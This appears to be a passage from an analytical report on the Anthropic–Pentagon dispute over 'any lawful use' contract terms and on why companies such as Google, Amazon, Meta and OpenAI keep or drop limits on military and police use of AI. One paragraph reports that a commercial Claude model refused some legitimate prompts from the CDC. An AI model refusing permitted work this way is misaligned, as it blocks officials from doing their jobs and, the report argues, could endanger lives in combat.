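Despite the insults, the Pentagon reasonably argues that commanders need to know their software will perform a lawful task when they ask it to. An officer defending a ship against several missiles may have seconds to respond and cannot stop to ask whether Anthropic would consider the system's next step autonomous killing. Michael told the court that in December Anthropic's leaders had proposed something close to this, saying the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant to offer flexibility, but a military planner would take the proposal as a supplier's request to be consulted during a battle.

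The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the appeals court, made both OpenAI's point about accountable government and a practical one. It argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor's power to withhold or alter critical technology is an operational risk even if the vendor intends no sabotage.

Models sometimes refuse legitimate work. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the national public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and the Pentagon's own version had fewer restrictions, but the episode shows that refusals meant for dangerous users can also stop officials from doing their jobs. Such refusals are a nuisance in a hospital or an office but could kill people in combat.

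This is a good argument for buying from someone else, but a much weaker one for cutting Anthropic off from civilian agencies or forbidding contractors to use Claude in non-military work. The § 4713 designation is easier to defend than the wider bans because it applies only to the Pentagon's own systems and to contractors' work for it. If a contractor builds Claude into a product, the Pentagon could end up depending on a model it has decided not to buy. Lin pointed out that ordinary procurement rules already seem to deal with risky subcontractors, and that Michael's memorandum never mentioned the problem.

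There was little sign that the two limits had ever hindered the Pentagon. In the government's main example, an unnamed Anthropic executive talking to another supplier had questioned how the military used Claude in an operation. Michael identified no attempt to stop that use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

### OpenAI, Google and xAI

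Hegseth's January memorandum applied to every AI supplier, so OpenAI, Google and xAI faced the same demand. OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

OpenAI said it kept limits on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons very similar to those Anthropic was being punished for. If so, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI much the same limits that it had called an attempt to seize a veto when Anthropic asked for them.

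The wording of the bans probably matters more than the list. A ban on unlawful surveillance adds nothing to a contract that already allows only lawful uses, while a ban on all mass surveillance, lawful or not, contradicts the "any lawful use" provision. A contract containing both would need a rule for which prevails. How much OpenAI kept therefore depends on whether its terms forbid anything the law permits, and on whether OpenAI or the Pentagon decides disputed uses. This is unclear from OpenAI's public documents, because OpenAI reserves approval for itself in its usage policy but defers to accountable governments in its principles.

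Amodei did not believe the limits were real. In an internal memo that leaked in early March, he called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater" and some of the public messaging about it "straight up lies". He thought the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump and had argued for AI regulation. The memo is weak evidence about OpenAI's agreement because Amodei runs OpenAI's closest rival and wrote it within hours of losing the government's business. Lin's finding of retaliation fits his political explanation, but she did not compare the two companies' terms.

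Google and xAI did not publicly fight the Pentagon over the provision, although Google's employees objected to its 2026 deal. Under Hegseth's memorandum, any AI contract they signed after 9 January should include "any lawful use" unless officials made an exception. Hegseth said other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns, which suggests that both companies accepted the provision without much resistance, though he said this while trying to get Anthropic to give in. The two companies may have negotiated limits privately, but neither has defended a refusal in court, and outsiders have no comparable record of who would decide whether the Pentagon had violated a limit.

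Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Groups of former service secretaries, retired judges and Catholic theologians also filed in support, as did the technology industry's trade associations. The court's docket lists no brief from OpenAI, Google or xAI themselves.

### What refusing cost Anthropic

Anthropic's largest loss figures are forecasts. It told Lin that the orders, if they stood in full, would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50 to 100 per cent and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". The government did not rebut this estimate, which assumed that Anthropic could do no business with federal agencies or military contractors. The designation that survived is much narrower, so the loss should be smaller.

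The documented losses are more modest. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. The appeals court said in April that the Pentagon had terminated its contracts with Anthropic, but the government's lawyers later argued to Lin that nobody had yet terminated the company's federal contracts. The court and the lawyers may have meant different contracts, but the discrepancy makes even this basic loss hard to confirm.

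Anthropic grew during the dispute, and the government's lawyers cited its higher valuation and reports from April and June of rising revenue as evidence that it had not been harmed. Lin gave the revenue reports little weight because her injunction had blocked the orders she was reviewing. But the § 4713 designation stayed in force during those months, so Anthropic evidently could lose the Pentagon's business and still expand. This does not show how it would have fared if every military contractor had dropped it.

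The government still wanted Anthropic's products. In April Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and discussed working with the White House. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos. The agency is part of the Pentagon, which was then removing Claude from its systems as a security risk.

Few suppliers could have fought the Pentagon this way. Anthropic had a model the government found hard to replace, fast-growing sales to private customers and the money for two lawsuits at once. A small developer that earned most of its income through defence contractors might have gone out of business in the month before Lin's first ruling.

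The next administration may not act as openly as this one. Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment before the paperwork existed and said it was for Anthropic's arrogance and politics, which gave Lin much of her evidence. More discreet officials could let a supplier's contract expire and choose a competitor, leaving very little for a court to review.

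## Comparing the cases and testing the theories

Google's pledges on weapons and surveillance lasted about six years and eight months. Amazon's police moratorium will not have lasted that long until February 2027. The table also includes the other companies' restrictions.

| Restriction | Began | Ended or first weakened | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, weapons and surveillance | June 2018 | February 2025 | About 6 years 8 months |
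| OpenAI, "military and warfare" | By March 2023 | January 2024 | At least 9 months |
| Meta, military use of Llama | July 2023 | November 2024 | About 15 months |
| IBM, Amazon and Microsoft, facial recognition | June 2020 | Still in force | 6 years 6 months by December 2026 |

OpenAI's start date is the least certain. The ban was in its March 2023 usage policy, but could have started as early as June 2020, when OpenAI first sold access to its models and so had commercial customers to restrict. The ban therefore lasted between nine months and three years seven months. Meta's figure covers the period from the release of Llama 2, its first model licensed for commercial use, to the exemption for US agencies. Meta's ban still applies to everyone outside the exempted group, after more than three years.

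Amazon's moratorium has lasted six and a half years and is still in force, while Google's pledges lasted six years and eight months before they were reversed. Amazon's figure is only a minimum, which statisticians call censored, so it is fairer to compare the restrictions at the same age. Google's pledges, Amazon's moratorium and Microsoft's were all intact after six years, so this comparison gives no evidence that limits on police use are more durable.

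The timing of the changes is more informative. Between January 2024 and February 2025, all three military restrictions weakened, and none of the three on facial recognition did. If three of the six had been picked at random, the chance of picking exactly the military ones would have been 1 in 20. That figure overstates the evidence, because these six companies are discussed partly for fitting the pattern, and the three that loosened their rules could see one another doing it.

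### Heading off a law

Companies sometimes restrain themselves to avoid government regulation. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modelled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. Citizens who want a law have to organise, which takes time and money. If firms voluntarily do enough of what the citizens want, a law would add too little to justify the effort, and the firms escape stricter rules. The economists took growing membership of conservation groups as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely. As evidence for the model, they found that firms released less toxic waste as membership grew.

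A company that limits its technology to head off legislation should adopt the limit when a law looks likely and relax it once the danger has passed. The start of the police moratoria fits this theory, since they began the same week Democrats introduced their police reform bill, just after its introduction. Amazon also extended its moratorium two months after the House passed that bill again. But the bill died in the Senate and both companies kept their limits. Some threat of legislation remains, since lawmakers have revived their biometric moratorium bill, as Kimery (2026) reported in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*. But that bill would mainly affect federal agencies, which the companies' moratoria largely don't cover. Google's 2018 pledges fit the theory badly, since no American law against military AI was close to passing when Google made them.

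The experiments in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* tested whether companies' self-restraint reduces demand for laws. Voters, activists and government officials were less inclined to seek strict environmental rules once companies had adopted modest voluntary programmes, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. Not all facial recognition suppliers joined the moratoria, so Amazon and Microsoft probably did little to reduce pressure on Congress to legislate.

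Microsoft promised not to sell facial recognition to the police until a national law existed. If the moratoria made such a law less likely, Microsoft's promise helped to keep itself in force.

### Campaigns against companies

Activists who can't get a law may go after the company instead. Baron (2001), in *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy*, gave a formal account of such campaigns, in which the activist's power comes from the chance that the public will join in. Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, reduced a campaign to a demand, a reward *r* for accepting it and a harm *h* for refusing. Suppose the company earns π(x₀) if it carries on as before and π(x_D) if it gives in. It gives in only if

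π(x_D) + r ≥ π(x₀) − h.

Rearranging the condition gives π(x₀) − π(x_D) ≤ r + h, which means the profit lost by conceding must be no more than the reward plus the harm avoided.

Baron and Diermeier's model also covers how much activists should demand. In their worked example, the best demand is inversely proportional to the square of what each step of concession costs the company, so if that cost doubles, the activist should ask for a quarter as much. Activists should therefore win sweeping concessions from companies with little to lose, which fits police facial recognition well. Google in 2018 is harder to place because its pledges sounded sweeping but were vague and left it free to do a good deal of military work.

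Companies with well-known brands are also easier to pressure. When the Rainforest Action Network wanted to stop logging in old forests, it first pressed Kinko's, Home Depot and Lowe's to stop buying the wood. Boise Cascade, a timber company most shoppers had never heard of, gave way after losing those customers. NEC and the other specialist suppliers of facial recognition resemble Boise Cascade, except that their customers are police departments, which no one can boycott.

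Baron (2003), in *Going Head to Head*, gave an example of a successful boycott. In 1995 Greenpeace opposed Shell's plan to sink the Brent Spar, an old oil storage platform, at sea. Sales at Shell's German petrol stations fell by 20 to 30 per cent, and Shell abandoned the plan less than two months after activists first occupied the platform. Drivers could punish Shell by stopping at a different petrol station. Baron also warned that most boycotts probably fail, and that people generally remember the ones that worked.

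A company that concedes is at a disadvantage until its competitors do the same. After Citigroup accepted the Rainforest Action Network's demands on lending, its chief executive offered to telephone Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase and urge them to follow. Microsoft's call for a national law makes sense for the same reason, because a law would bind Clearview as well. But the model covers only a single encounter. A company that has conceded could wait for the activists to move on and then reverse its decision, and the theory alone doesn't explain why Amazon hasn't.

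### Promises a company can take back

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, asked what makes a promise or threat believable. Staking a reputation works only if outsiders can see both the commitment and the outcome. Loopholes and vague limits weaken a threat because everyone can see how the person making it might later avoid carrying it out. He borrowed the journalist Walter Lippmann's image of a jewellery shop's plate glass window, which anyone can break but not without causing an uproar.

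AWS could delete Amazon's police clause in a minute, but reporters would notice. The risk of a public outcry doesn't protect a limit on what analysts do with a language model on a classified network, because the public cannot see whether anyone has broken it. Google's list was public and famous, yet Google abandoned it anyway. The risk of an outcry protects a promise only if the company wants to avoid the outcry more than it wants what it would gain by breaking the promise.

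A promise is stronger when someone else has the power to enforce it. In Schelling's words, "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise". None of the six companies gave civil-rights groups or the public that power. Israel's Project Nimbus contract, however, reportedly bars Amazon and Google from cutting Israel off. Amazon's commitment to keep serving the Israeli military is therefore firmer than its commitment not to serve the American police, and it gives Amazon a reason to tell protesters that it can't withdraw.

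In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) studied promises made by the English Crown, which had far more power than any company. They argued that a rule's effects depend on how easily the ruler can revise it. The Stuart kings extracted loans under threat and repaid them late or on changed terms. After the revolution of 1688 the Crown needed Parliament's consent to alter its agreements, and within nine years government borrowing had grown more than tenfold because lenders now expected to be repaid.

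Before that, rulers had relied on reputation, which failed in two situations. A richer source of money might appear, as when Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale. Or a war might threaten the ruler's survival, making immediate cash more important than lenders' future trust.

Both have rough counterparts here. Defence offered more money than police departments did, and a company that fears losing the race to build AI may care less about its reputation in ten years. All six companies can revise their own rules, so by North and Weingast's argument all six restrictions are fragile, including those that have lasted. On this reading, Amazon's moratorium survives because no police customer has offered enough money to test it.

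Giving someone a veto does not automatically solve the problem. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, argued that dividing power among several bodies can make a government's promises more credible, but that this depends on what those bodies want. A board of directors eager for defence contracts would not have stopped Google from deleting its ban.

### Whether AI companies keep voluntary commitments

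Researchers have begun to check systematically whether AI companies keep their promises, though mostly promises of another kind. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the Biden administration, including testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it). The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

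The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 companies, including IBM and Meta, scored zero. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Google, Microsoft and Amazon, all scored at least 60 per cent.

These figures measure what companies disclosed more than what they did. A company that guarded its weights perfectly and published nothing about it would score zero, and the companies had mostly not promised to publish anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledged this and recommended that future commitments specify what counts as fulfilling them and let the public check compliance.

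The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulation covering the same issues took effect, which is close to Microsoft's condition for selling to the police. But none of the eight commitments required a company to turn away customers. OpenAI scored highest, based on evidence from a period in which it also deleted its military ban, so a good record on testing and reporting doesn't reliably predict whether a company will keep refusing business.

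### When a limit is worth keeping

The theories about campaigns and commitments can be combined in a simple rule. A company keeps a limit while

F + R < C,

where F is forgone revenue, R is expected retaliation by the customer it refuses, and C is the expected cost of reversing. All three cover the same period, say a year. "Expected" means the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. C includes lawsuits, lost customers, departing staff and anything else that makes a reversal painful, including the discomfort of managers who believed in the limit. Baron and Diermeier's condition has no R, because in their model only the activist can do harm.

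Every number in this example is invented.

| | Limit on police | Limit on the military |
|---|---|---|
| Forgone revenue (F) | $1 million | $100 million |
| Expected retaliation (R) | None | 20% chance of losing $500 million: $100 million |
| F + R | $1 million | $200 million |
| Expected cost of reversing (C) | 10% chance of losing $50 million: $5 million | 30% chance of losing $500 million: $150 million |
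| Decision | Keep | Drop |

In the military column, the revenue and the retaliation are each $100 million, and reversing costs $150 million. Neither would be enough alone to cause a reversal, but together they are. An outsider who saw only the reversal could not tell which of them had mattered, and two people who each credited a different one would both be partly right.

The rule may also explain why Meta made an exception. If exempting friendly governments while keeping the ban for others had an expected cost of only $60 million, either the revenue or the retaliation alone would have justified it. Drafting also matters under the rule, because a narrow limit makes F small and an easily checked one makes C large.

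Nobody outside a company can measure F, R or C, so anyone can choose values afterwards that fit whatever happened. The rule is more useful for working out what must have changed between two decisions. Google kept its pledges in 2018 and dropped them in 2025, even though the direct income at stake was a smaller share of its cloud revenue in 2025. Something else must have changed: the business Google expected later, its fear of losing that business, or its estimate of the damage from a reversal.

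### Three more cases

The six original restrictions suggested the pattern, so other cases are a fairer test of it. In December 2018, six months after publishing its AI principles, Google announced that its cloud business would not sell a general-purpose facial recognition service until it had worked through the technical and policy questions. Amazon and Microsoft were selling one at the time. Google has not announced a change to that policy, though The New York Times reported in March 2024 that Israeli officers in Gaza had been identifying people with Google Photos, a consumer product.

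Google made two promises in the same year, under largely the same leadership. By 2025 it had kept the one about selling facial recognition and deleted the one about weapons. This fits the original pattern, but it counts against the idea that only narrow limits last, because Google refused to sell the product to anyone, from airports to shops, much as IBM did in 2020.

Meta's retreat from facial recognition fits less well. In November 2021 it said it would stop recognising people in Facebook photographs and delete the face data of more than a billion users. Earlier that year a court had approved a $650 million settlement between the company and users in Illinois, which has a strict law on biometric data. In October 2024 Meta began testing facial recognition again, to catch fraudulent advertisements using celebrities' faces and to help people locked out of their accounts.

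Then in February 2026 The New York Times reported that Meta planned to let its smart glasses identify people, and quoted an internal document that proposed launching while civil-society groups were busy with other concerns. If the Times report is right, the document is unusually direct evidence that a company considered C and looked for a moment when it would be low. A company can evidently drop its limits on facial recognition when it has a valuable use for the technology itself, even if no army or police force asks for it.

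The last case, which did not involve a customer, is Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause developing more powerful models if its safeguards were not adequate for them. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped this pledge and, under its new policy, would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth met Amodei to demand that Anthropic drop its two limits on military use.

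Anthropic gave up one restriction and defended two others in the same week. If it had paused, it could have lost most of its future business while its rivals carried on, a threat similar to the one that makes rulers fear for their survival in North and Weingast's account. The military limits blocked a few uses, and Anthropic could keep selling Claude to almost everyone else. But when it refused to drop them, it did not know how severely the Pentagon would punish it, and a company that cared only about F and R might well have given in.

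### The cases against the factors

The ratings in this table are judgements. "Visible harm" means that outsiders can see who suffered and which company supplied the technology.

| Case | Forgone revenue | Buyer's power | Visible harm | Scope | Trigger condition | Rivals' conduct | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, facial recognition | Low | Low | High | One product, all buyers | None | Specialists kept selling | Kept in form |
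| Amazon, police | Low | Low | High | Narrow | None | IBM had left; specialists kept selling | Kept |
| Microsoft, police | Low | Low | High | Narrow | National law | IBM and Amazon had restricted sales | Kept |
| Google, facial recognition sales | Probably low | Low | High | One product, all buyers | Google's own review | Amazon and Microsoft were selling | Kept |
| Meta, face recognition | Rising | None | High | Its own product | None | Unclear | Partly reversed |
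| OpenAI, military | Moderate | High | Low | Broad | None | Cloud rivals already sold to the military | Deleted |
| Meta, Llama | Indirect | High | Low | Broad | None | OpenAI had loosened its rule | Exception |
| Google, weapons and surveillance | Moderate | High | High in 2018, lower later | Broad | None | OpenAI and Meta had loosened theirs | Deleted |
| Anthropic, pause | Very high | None | Low | Broad | Adequate safeguards | Rivals kept developing | Withdrawn |
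| Anthropic, two military limits | Moderate | High | Low | Narrow | None | OpenAI made a deal | Kept |

Competitors seem to matter mainly when falling behind them is expensive, an effect already counted in forgone revenue. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft acted within four days of one another, and the military reversals also came close together, which could suggest that rivals' conduct was important. But Amazon and Microsoft kept their police limits even while Clearview sold to thousands of departments.

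Forgone revenue fits the ten cases in the table better than the other theories do. The main exception is Anthropic's two military limits, the only restrictions in the table that a company kept despite both opposition from a valuable customer and an explicit threat.

### One company with two buyers

Amazon is the cleanest comparison because the company and the product are the same in both cases. It withholds face comparison from American detectives but supplied Rekognition to the Israeli military, reportedly knowing what the military wanted it for. So Amazon cannot be objecting to facial recognition itself.

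The danger of a false match does not explain the difference either. Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Israeli facial recognition in Gaza had wrongly identified civilians as militants and led to wrongful detentions. No one has tied those errors to Rekognition, but the same risk made American police searches notorious. The buyers differed in almost everything else. Israel had the Nimbus contract and its protections, and a wrongly detained Palestinian has much less chance than Christopher Gatlin of taking Amazon to an American court.

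Police departments are weak customers partly because local politicians and residents can stop them from buying. *Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (Jannene, 2026) describes how Milwaukee's police gave up the technology, which they still thought useful, the day after residents spent more than three hours criticising it before the city's Fire and Police Commission. The department had no system of its own and had been asking other agencies to run its searches. One commissioner said she had only just learned of this arrangement. A department in that position can hardly threaten Amazon, whereas the Pentagon is a stronger customer because no local commission can order it to stop using a product.

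Microsoft also treated its buyers differently. It refused to sell facial recognition to the police but supplied headsets to the US Army. This comparison is weaker than the Amazon one because the products differ. It still rules out the company's general character as an explanation, since Brad Smith defended both decisions.

### One buyer with several companies

Israel's military bought from both Amazon and Microsoft. *Guardian* (2026), an article by the Hungarian news site 444 on the leaked Rekognition documents, contrasts Amazon with Microsoft, which cut off some of the military's services in 2025. The obvious explanation is that Amazon had signed away its right to cut off services and Microsoft had not. That would be good evidence for Schelling's point about promises that someone else can enforce.

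But the comparison is premature. Microsoft acted about seven weeks after the Guardian reported on its role. The Guardian published its Rekognition findings on 16 November 2026, so Amazon will not have had as long to respond until early January 2027. Its inaction so far is another censored observation, because it may still act.

The Pentagon case is a better test because the Pentagon made the same demand of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI at about the same time. It had the same power as a buyer over all four companies, and their 2025 awards had the same ceiling, so neither factor can explain why only Anthropic held out in public.

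The companies differed in their own estimates of C, and perhaps in their convictions. Anthropic had built its reputation on safety and might have lost staff and customers by giving in. Amodei may also have believed what he wrote. The cost rule cannot distinguish between these explanations, since it counts a manager's principles as one more cost of reversing. The Pentagon comparison also cannot show why OpenAI, Meta and Google reversed their bans in 2024 and 2025, when no one had yet made such a demand.

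### Factors that come together

These comparisons weaken several explanations. The contrast between Amazon's two buyers counts against the idea that general unease about facial recognition kept the moratoria in place. Narrow wording isn't necessary for a commitment to last, since IBM and Google withheld a product from everyone. It isn't enough either, since Google deleted a surveillance pledge that ruled out only violations of accepted norms. Amazon's moratorium has lasted without a trigger condition, so that isn't necessary either. A reversal doesn't require the national-security argument, because Anthropic dropped its pause pledge over competition with other developers.

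Forgone revenue, the buyer's power and what a company expected to lose by reversing all remain possible explanations, but they occur together in the military cases, which makes their effects hard to separate. The Pentagon is rich, can punish a supplier, does much of its work in secret and can appeal to national security. An American police department usually has little money or power, and local newspapers report its mistakes. Even if each of the table's six factors could take only two values, there would be 64 possible combinations. Ten cases can cover at most ten of them, and no statistical method can recover the rest.

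A large national police force would be a useful test case because it would combine a police force's visible mistakes with a government's budget. If Amazon refused to provide it with face comparison, that would suggest that the risk of wrongful arrests matters more than the buyer's size, while agreement would suggest the opposite. IBM's contract with the British Home Office is the closest example so far. It suggests that size matters more, although IBM could argue that its 2020 letter never ruled out the work.
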